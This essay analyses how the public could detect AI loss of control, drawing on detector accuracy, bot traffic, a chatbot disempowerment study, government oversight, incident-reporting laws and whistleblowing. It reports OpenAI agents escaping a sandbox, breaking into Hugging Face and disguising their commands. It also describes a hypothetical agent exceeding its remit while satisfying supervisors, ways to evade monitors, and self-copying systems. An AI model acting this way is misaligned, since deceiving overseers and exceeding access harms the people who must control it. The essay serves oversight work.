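The text people read probably contains less AI writing than the web as a whole. The share was 11.6% on the most linked sites, such as Wikimedia's and the Financial Times's, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. In a separate study, Graphite found that AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT results. Local news may be more affected. An audit of 1,500 American newspapers, cited by Visokay and colleagues, detected AI use in about 9% of articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers. Readers of these papers might notice fewer named reporters, fewer quotes from people they know, and nobody at the paper who can say where a story came from.

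### How far to trust a detector

AI text detectors look for words and sentence patterns that models use more often than people do. They work well on unaltered AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and both classified all 400 correctly. Either detector could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5% of human texts, because the test included only 200 of them. Graphite measured false alarm rates of 1.4% to 1.8% for three detectors on articles published before ChatGPT.

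Detectors are less accurate when people and AI share the writing. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test in which two other detectors caught 91% to 94% of text straight from a model, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. Writers can also use a "humanizer", a tool that rewords AI text to get it past detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), one humanizer lowered Pangram's average score almost to zero, and Pangram and GPTZero then barely agreed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that a stricter setting, which counted GPTZero's "mixed" and low-confidence labels as AI use, raised its false alarm rate about tenfold.

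Researchers can correct a total for errors like these. The simplest version is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged 10% of pages, but it also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it catches 93% of AI text, the true share is (10 − 1) / (93 − 1), or about 9.8%. If most AI text is rewritten human work and the detector catches only 25% of AI text, the true share is (10 − 1) / (25 − 1), or about 38%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate correction, with error rates that vary by language, length and type of site. These studies are more reliable on the direction of change than on the exact level.

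Someone checking a single text can't average out a detector's errors. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the matter was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote about it.

### Bots that visit web pages

Bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to the internet company Cloudflare. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported this as the moment when machines overtook people online. The "dead internet theory" is an old forum idea that bots produce most online activity. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) also uses Cloudflare data but counts every web request, which gives a bot share of 35.5% for July to September. This share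 is probably lower because a person's browser usually makes many requests to load the images and other parts of a single page.

Even the date when bots overtook people in web traffic is uncertain. The security firm Thales puts it in 2023, while VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* reports that non-AI bots were already requesting more pages than people at the start of 2025. It adds that Cloudflare's page measure excludes video, apps and email.

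Most of these bots are not AI agents. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare attributed 4.5% of page requests to Google's search crawler alone and 4.2% to all other AI bots. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, according to the security firm HUMAN, but it started from a very low base. Some agents also imitate human visitors well enough to avoid being counted.

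Traffic is a poor measure of influence, because a crawler can fetch a page a thousand times without persuading anyone or buying anything. Traffic figures would matter more if agents were choosing what people bought or read. Osmonbekov cites an estimate from the research firm PitchBook that agents handle only about 1% of the $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them. A shopkeeper might notice agents making more of these choices before any statistician did, if website visits rose while enquiries from people fell.

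### Changes in human language

Web pages increasingly contain the words and punctuation typical of chatbots. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023, and that the frequency of words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled. But they counted pages written by both people and AI. The share written by AI was growing, so the averages would have risen even if people had not changed how they write.

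Speech is better evidence of an effect on people. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reported in 2024 that "delve" and similar words had become more common in academic talks on YouTube after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that AI had drafted, as British members of parliament also appear to do. The change suggests that a few widely used models can influence how very many people express themselves. Borrowed vocabulary is harmless, and people have long picked up phrases from television, but opinions might spread in a similar way and be much harder to notice.

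### Who is doing the persuading

AI accounts can already take part in public arguments without other people noticing. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, some under invented identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it had ended.

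Investigators used to find networks of fake accounts partly by looking for the same text posted many times. AI can give every account its own style and opinions, so this method works less well, and the platform's private records of logins and payments become more important. An ordinary user can still check whether an account existed before the argument began, but this is only weak evidence of whether the account is fake.

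An AI-run campaign is propaganda if a person chose the message, and that person is still in control. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel whose operators had used its models. An AI that tries to persuade people on its own initiative is much rarer. The closest public example is a blog post in which an AI agent attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh. Readers could not tell whether a person had ordered the post until the agent's owner released the agent's instructions.

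Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that conversations with AI models had shifted the political opinions of people in Britain. They tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 participants and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers chose which positions the models argued for, so the results provide little evidence about what a model would argue for on its own.

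Opinion could also drift without any campaign if the most widely used models all leaned slightly the same way. Anyone can ask chatbots from several companies the same question and see whether one stands out, but this comparison would not reveal a slant they all share. Independent researchers could do better by asking a fixed set of questions every month and publishing how the answers change.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

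Many people use AI to settle private questions as well as to read the news. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. The largest study of how chatbot use affects people's own judgement is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and the University of Toronto. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

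The study treats people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might tell this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into valuing growth over nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

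The researchers used 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. A transcript seldom reveals what a user truly values, so the grades mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

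BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives two of the rates in plain numbers. Figures in the table's right-hand column can be higher than those in the middle column because they include cases where the potential for disempowerment was only moderate.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
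| Value judgements | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up 40% of the total. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, choose the emojis and tell them when to send it. In other conversations, Claude told people that ordinary events proved somebody was stalking them.

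Among conversations that users rated, which cover a longer period, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, since the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

The study has substantial limits. It covers one company's chatbot for one week, and a single conversation can't reveal a dependence that grows over months. Anthropic was also studying its own product, with its own model as the judge. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A judge that graded everything "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe".

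### Why people may not notice a loss

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This makes sense, because agreement is pleasant and a finished message saves effort. But companies use people's ratings to teach models which answers are good, so a model could learn to encourage deference. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers for this purpose and found that it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

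People are more likely to notice a loss of control when something goes visibly wrong. Some users sent messages drafted by Claude and came back upset after the other person reacted badly, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted a false belief still held it. Someone who takes bad career advice might never find out it was bad, because they can't see how the other choice would have gone. Asking the same chatbot whether they chose well wouldn't give them an independent check.

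Reliance can also feel like gaining power. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users closely and found that their habits depended on how much they felt AI increased their ability to act. Pew Research Center's *Internet, Science & Tech* reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Both findings are about how people feel, and people can also find a confident wrong answer helpful.

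The users may be right. People defer to doctors and accountants without losing control of their lives, and Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill does not have to disempower anyone. A sailor with satellite navigation can manage without knowing the stars. But a patient can ask another doctor, whereas a second chatbot may run on the same model as the first.

People can check their own reliance on AI by writing down a decision before asking it, then seeing how often its answer changes the decision and whether the reasons still seem good a week later. They can also make one kind of decision without AI for a while. Finding this very difficult suggests that they depend on AI, though it doesn't show that society does. A similar difficulty across a whole profession would be more serious, because no experienced people would be left to notice the AI's mistakes.

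### Decisions and revenue in government

Voters influence a government through the ministers they elect, and those ministers need officials who can carry out a change of policy. If AI makes the decisions and officials only approve them, voters can replace the minister and still get much the same decisions.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether officials check an AI's recommendations before approving them. An official who must approve 200 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has two minutes and 15 seconds for each. A department could publish how often its officials overrule the AI, but that figure wouldn't show how many mistakes they missed. If they overruled 20 of 10,000 recommendations, they might have caught all of the AI's mistakes or only 20 out of 200. Airports test whether staff are paying attention by using software that adds pictures of weapons to some X-ray images of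 luggage. Similarly, a benefits office could put deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue and publish the share that officials caught, provided that it removed the rest before they affected anyone.

Bollinger and colleagues found that oversight tends to weaken as agents prove useful. People review the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done and give it authority they never meant to give. Bollinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to publish an iPhone app. The agent invented a phone number instead of asking for the real one, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs.

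Citizens may notice bad decisions quickly and still struggle to get them stopped. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated income calculations to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Recipients knew something was wrong as soon as the letters arrived, but the scheme ran for years. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and ministers could have ended it at any time. Citizens could receive the same letters from a system that nobody knew how to replace, so the letters alone would not show whether the government had lost control.

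Governments also have a financial reason to listen to workers, whose wages they tax. In the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes provided about 35% of US federal revenue and corporate income tax about 11%. Anyone can follow these shares in Treasury reports. If AI replaced many workers, the payroll share would probably fall and the government would need other taxpayers. An ageing population, a tax cut or new tariffs could also lower that share. A government funded by company taxes would still answer to voters if its elections and courts worked, so a change in revenue is only a reason to look more closely at those institutions.

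### An agent with legitimate access

The second threat model by Bollinger and colleagues concerns an agent that an institution has deliberately installed and that gradually exceeds its remit. In their example, a defence ministry gives an AI system access to its inventory, purchasing, transport and budgets. The system pursues its assigned efficiency targets. Over six months, it reroutes supplies according to its own assessment of threats and makes purchases that commanders did not intend, while giving explanations that satisfy its supervisors. The ministry discovers the problem in combat, when front-line units run short and it has become too dependent on the system to change course quickly.

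This requires no escape or break-in, and Bollinger and colleagues think existing AI is capable of it. Attribution is easy because everybody knows which system is making the decisions. Recognising that the system no longer serves the institution is harder, since its results may look good by the measures it was told to improve.

Outsiders could look for the effects in public records:

- **Procurement databases** might show contracts going to fewer and fewer suppliers, or a series of amendments that each widen the AI system's role slightly.
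- **Budgets** might depart from the institution's published strategy without a decision to change it.
- **Company and regulatory filings** might describe a process as "AI-driven" that earlier filings called "AI-assisted".

Citizens can also use freedom of information laws to request some unpublished records. Many of these sources go back decades, so they provide a baseline from before AI. Bollinger and colleagues rate such records high for feasibility but medium for detection value.

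Even medium may be too high for any single record. Contracts also become concentrated when companies merge, when officials are corrupt, or when one supplier is better. An AI system working as intended might concentrate them for the last of these reasons. An annual budget report could also arrive after the six months in the example were over. A city council's purchasing would be much easier for the public to monitor than the military's, because defence ministries keep many of the relevant records secret.

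US federal agencies generally have to publish a justification when they award a large contract without open competition. A statement in such a justification that the agency could not operate without its current AI supplier would be better evidence of dependence than a change in spending, particularly if the agency had tried and failed to replace the system. The details of the failed attempt would matter, because governments depended on software suppliers long before AI.

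### Three questions for a public service

A citizen facing an AI-assisted decision about a benefit, a permit or a school place can ask whether people still control the service. Nobody has shown that the questions proposed below would detect loss of control.

**Can a named person explain the decision?** The explanation should refer to the facts of the case. An official could read out reasons that an AI wrote, so a good follow-up question is which fact would have changed the result. Someone who understands the decision can usually answer this.

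**Can that person overturn it?** An official may have formal authority to overturn a decision but lack the time to use it, or get into trouble for doing so. The number of decisions staff reversed last year, and how long the reversals took, would be better evidence that they can. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions with serious effects, but it does not guarantee that the reviewer will consider the case carefully.

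**Can the service run without the AI?** The best evidence is when it last did so and how many cases it handled. Hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail, and a benefits office could do something similar. This question matters most for loss of control because the answer shows whether people could take the work back. An office with an obedient AI might still fail the test because its trained staff had left.

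Many public offices would have failed some of these questions before ChatGPT, so one bad answer is weak evidence. Asking many services the same questions every year would reveal more. If 40 of 50 councils could process housing claims without AI one year but only 10 could two years later, people's ability to take back control would clearly have declined, regardless of the quality of the decisions.

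### What democracy indices would miss

The best-known democracy indices were designed to detect human threats such as rigged elections, censorship and coups. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, combines the judgements of thousands of country experts. The American organisation Freedom House scores each country on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, and the Economist Intelligence Unit uses 60 indicators in five categories.

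Freedom House scores countries partly on whether elected representatives determine the government's policies, which is close to the problem here. Analysts normally use this question to assess the power of armies, foreign states or wealthy businesspeople. They could apply it to AI only if they knew that ministers were approving plans the ministers did not understand, which outsiders can't see. A country could hold fair elections, protect its journalists and keep a high score while its officials lost the ability to change what AI systems decided.

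The indices would also miss a change in how voters form their opinions. If most people chose a party by asking a chatbot, turnout might still be high and the count honest. A falling score would not point to AI either, because it usually means a human leader is weakening the courts or the press. Freedom House or V-Dem could add a question on whether government agencies can still work without AI, but the experts answering it would depend on what the agencies were willing to tell them.

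## How companies' knowledge reaches the public

Evidence held by AI companies, or by the firms that host their models, reaches the public when a law requires disclosure, the company publishes it, or someone leaks it. Occasionally, outsiders can also detect an event's effects themselves.

### Reporting laws

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

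- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model kills or injures somebody.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

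The third item covers loss of control only when someone is hurt, and the law does not define the term. The developer of an AI system that ran on the internet for months without hurting anyone would have to report the system only if it met the conditions about deception.

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The public cannot request the report, because the law exempts it from the California Public Records Act. The office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that names no companies. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, under Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code.

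New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It uses California's definition of an incident, but developers must report within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that an incident has happened, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting requirements, so New York could close some gaps without passing another law.

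In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The AI Act requires them to do so "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code is voluntary, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, but the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance.

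| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What developers report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
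| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What outsiders get | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No routine publication |

California can seek penalties of at most $1 million per violation, while the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also demand information or access to a model. But it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which do not include the public.

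None of these rules requires a cloud company to report a suspicious model that a customer runs on its machines. It can also be unclear which developers the California law covers. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, probably because companies seldom reveal how much computing power they used for training.

### What the laws would have required after the Hugging Face attack

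When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only California's fourth category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), two lawyers examined each of its conditions. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. The lawyers thought the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet.

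The exception in California's AI law covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. That was defensible at the time. Two weeks later, investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had disguised some of their commands. This strengthens the case for deception but doesn't establish whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased, so it is still uncertain whether the attack met the threshold.

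OpenAI staff linked the attack to their own agents on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. If the attack had been reportable everywhere and all the laws had been in force, the announcement would have come before every reporting deadline. New York's would have fallen on 23 July, the EU's five-day deadline on 25 July and California's on 4 August.

The larger delay came before the company recognised the incident, and a short reporting deadline does little to reduce that delay. Staff had dismissed a monitoring alert on 27 June. If they had recognised an incident that day, New York would have required a report by 30 June and the EU by 2 July, both more than a week before the break-in at Hugging Face. California's deadline would have been 12 July, the day after the break-in.

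The report could have been very brief, since California and New York require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Even if the state had received this report, the public would have had to wait for the first yearly summary, 164 days after OpenAI's announcement, and that summary would not have named OpenAI.

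Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They also want the law to cover surprising behaviour that changes what governments know about the risks. A company busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and the details later. This seems better than the present rule, under which a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knows whether it must report it.

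Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California law has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If the first yearly summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether there were none, none met the definition, or companies failed to report incidents that did.

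In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that by early December Newsom was planning an order to help agencies put new AI laws into practice faster. OpenAI, which had opposed the vetoed bill, now also wants a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

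### System cards and voluntary incident reports

Anyone can read a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and risks. California's law requires large developers to publish part of this information when they release a frontier model. They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security details but generally have to explain the cuts. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general can sue over a dishonest card.

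The duty starts when a company makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company needs no card, however heavily staff use it. Large developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are confidential too.

A system card is most useful when readers compare it with the previous one to check whether a worrying test result has improved, whether the company has dropped the test, and whether outsiders still had access. They can do the same with the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they neared certain danger levels. This is a public sign of weaker precautions, though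 not of a system escaping control.

Incident reports are rarer. Only three of the 13 companies in a Stanford University group's study regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no US law similarly requires AI companies to tell the public about a containment failure. In July 2026, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean their models had never escaped, and both companies confirmed break-ins within two months.

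OpenAI released its account of the summer in stages. The announcement of 21 July named one of the models involved and mentioned a more capable unreleased one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI added seven bullet points a week later, while Hugging Face published a 23-page report. The bullet points identified the software whose flaw had let the agents out and disclosed that agents had broken into four accounts on four public services, without naming the services. The events of May came out on 5 August and the full technical report on 26 August.

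Britain's AISI published a much fuller first report, seven days after its network alert. It disclosed how many runs were affected, which models were responsible, how the most serious attack unfolded, and that no monitor had covered the exercise. OpenAI published a comparable account 37 days after linking the attack to its own agents.

Some of the difference is fair, because AISI had to explain ten runs while OpenAI had to reconstruct the behaviour of about 1,200 agents. OpenAI also had reason to withhold the name of the flawed software until its maker could fix it. But AISI is a public body whose job is to find such problems, and the models belonged to other organisations, whereas OpenAI had customers to reassure and possible legal trouble ahead. A reader in late July could not have known whether OpenAI left out the events of May because it had not yet pieced them together or because it preferred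 not to mention them.

Even the full report was incomplete. Independent researchers later revealed the RubyGems attack, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI let outside investigators in but, according to Mission Local, limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. A company's first account is therefore reasonable evidence of the failures it admits, but much weaker evidence that there were no others.

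### The Mythos leak

In March 2026 Anthropic left unpublished material in a data store that anyone could search. The files included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, with a warning about its hacking abilities. Outside security researchers found the files, and Fortune reported the story. Anthropic closed off the store, blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model, which it officially announced in April.

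The public learned from the leak, before Anthropic was ready to announce it, that the company had a stronger model and considered it dangerous. But an accidental leak exposes only what someone failed to secure. These files were material for Anthropic's website, so they showed what the company planned to say about the model. They didn't include the logs that would show how the model behaved when it was running inside the company.

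A leak is also hard to judge without confirmation, since a forger could write a convincing draft announcement. Anthropic removed that doubt by quickly admitting that its leaked draft was real. If a company refuses to comment, several independent sources are better evidence than one document. The Financial Times had four for its report on Amazon's coding agent.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who leaks deliberately can choose the evidence that matters, but may lose their job or face a lawsuit. In June 2024, current and former AI company staff, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A year later, Somani and colleagues at RAND recommended that governments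 create disclosure channels and safeguards for whistleblowers.

SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each person who files one a monthly update on what the company has done about it.

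However, the law protects few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. It now covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law probably would not cover an engineer who came across something alarming while working on a product, or someone at an outside testing firm such as Irregular, which ran the tests behind several of the summer's break-ins.

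Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so it may not cover warnings about conduct that is dangerous but legal. For instance, if OpenAI was not required to report the Hugging Face attack, an engineer who told the state that the company had failed to report it could have claimed protection for doing so only if they reasonably believed that a report was required.

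Even covered employees are protected only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This part of the law would not have protected the whistleblower in *AI 2027*, who gives a memo to the *New York Times*. The attorney general does not have to publish individual reports, only to send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year, also from January 2027. The public may therefore hear nothing about a tip unless the state acts on it.

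European law gives whistleblowers broader protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But it gives limited help to the many researchers who work for AI companies in California.

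Staff can also speak out together without revealing secrets. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. The number of signatures makes it harder to single anyone out, but outsiders learn only the signatories' opinion from the letter, not the evidence behind it.

### How Sweden revealed Chernobyl

On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station set off a radiation alarm. Staff suspected a leak from their own plant, but found none. The radioactive material was on people's shoes, so it had come from outside. Its composition pointed to a damaged reactor rather than a bomb, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got a denial. That evening, nearly three days after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, about 1,100 kilometres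 from Forsmark, Soviet television admitted that there had been an accident.

Sweden could do this because the fallout crossed the border whether or not the Soviet government wanted it to, and because sensitive instruments were already running for another purpose. Analyzing the fallout could also reveal something about its source.

The discovery at Hugging Face was similar in some ways. A company with good instruments noticed an attack from outside and published its findings, which helped OpenAI recognise its own agents. But while the composition of fallout can identify its source, AI activity usually has no comparable marker. The Python registry PyPI could recognise a package as malicious without identifying the Anthropic model that had uploaded it, and the messages on public wikis were not connected to OpenAI for months.

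Not everything that happens inside an AI company has effects outside it. A model that deceived its testers, or quietly obtained passwords on an internal network, would leave nothing for outsiders to measure. Outsiders are best able to detect an agent that attacks other people's systems, and can hardly detect a takeover that is still being prepared.

### Citizens as inspectors

Arms-control specialists have long considered asking ordinary people to help enforce treaties. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, promoted the idea as "societal verification". Under this proposal, countries that gave up nuclear weapons would pass laws giving every citizen the right and the duty to report a secret weapons programme to an international authority. Scientists and technicians would be especially valuable informants, because a government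 could hardly build a bomb without them.

Insiders can reveal valuable information, but they may be punished for it. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs and details of Israel's secret nuclear weapons work. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Outsiders can uncover some secrets at less risk. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert.

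Parts of the idea apply to AI. Neighbours and satellite analysts can find large data centres, and employees of cloud companies could report customers who seem to be running a stolen model. California has a small version of a citizens' reporting system. Members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

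A reporting system also needs a clear rule, so that people know what counts as a violation. If a treaty bans nuclear warheads, an inspector can say whether an object is one. No treaty bans uncontrolled AI, and California officials had to argue about whether a break-in by hundreds of agents met the state's definition. Citizens would be more useful as inspectors if governments adopted simple limits, such as a ban on training models above a certain size in an unregistered data centre.

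Secrecy is also easier to keep when fewer people are involved. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people in the know, the chance that at least one comes forward is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

With ten people, it is only about 18%. A weapons programme needs many engineers and technicians, but a company that has handed most of its research to AI might need only a few people who understand what is going on.

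Rotblat's scheme also depended on somebody knowing about the violation. A government building a bomb in secret still has to tell the people who work on it. If an AI system were hiding its plans from the company that made it, even staff willing to risk prison would have nothing to report.

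## Whether public warning comes early enough to act

A warning is useful only if people can still do something when it reaches them. First a sign has to appear, and somebody has to recognise what it means. Then people with authority have to decide what to do, and their decision has to take effect. Warning comes early enough if

t_appear + t_recognise + t_decide + t_act < T

where T is the time from the start of the process to the point of no return. A quick diagnosis won't help if governments then need a year to agree on a response.

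Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) that by the time loss of control is evident, it may already be too late to prevent it. People therefore have to shorten the time it takes to warn the public and act, without knowing in advance how much time they have.

### When the number of copies doubles every three days

Suppose an AI system running on its own copies itself, and the number of copies doubles every three days. If the public needs twelve days to learn what is happening, the copies multiply by

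2^(12/3) = 16

In July 2026, the public took 12 days to learn whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The other figures here are invented. If an AI system started with 100 copies and doubled every three days, it would have 1,600 copies after 12 days. If people could clean up at most 10,000 copies, the system would reach that limit after about 20 days, so the public would have eight days to decide and act after finding out.

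Extra capacity gains responders little time when the number of copies doubles every three days. If they doubled their capacity to 20,000 copies, they would gain only three days, the same as if they had noticed the system three days sooner. To shrink the population, they would have to remove more than half of the copies every three days. If they removed 40%, there would still be 1.2 times as many copies as three days earlier (2 × 0.6).

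The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the copies doubled daily, a twelve-day delay would multiply them by 4,096, but if they doubled monthly, the same delay would add only about a third. Growth would also slow as the system ran out of money and machines. OpenAI's agents were misbehaving for 89 days before the public heard about it, and doubling every three days for that long would produce more than 800 million times as many copies, which is impossible. Limits on money and machines might stop the system before the point of no return, but it would be unsafe to rely on them.

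Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before people detect the danger. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Officials could therefore spend some of the eight days arguing over whether the incident was an emergency.

The public might see no sign of a takeover prepared inside a company until the system acted openly. In that case, a test that predicted trouble would be more useful than faster news. Huang and colleagues tried to build such a test by scoring 13 models on misaligned motives, the ability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a very low score on one pulls down the total. They also ran 400 simulated cases in which a model pursued a harmful goal while a monitor looked for misconduct.

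The total scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is promising, but with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. The simulated cases also combined the same kinds of behaviour that the score measures, which guaranteed some agreement. Outsiders could run such a test on models they can buy or download, but not on a company's internal model.

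### Collingridge's dilemma

Gradual disempowerment leaves much more time to act. The US labour share has been falling for over two decades, and anyone can look it up. But changing course becomes harder while people wait for clearer evidence.

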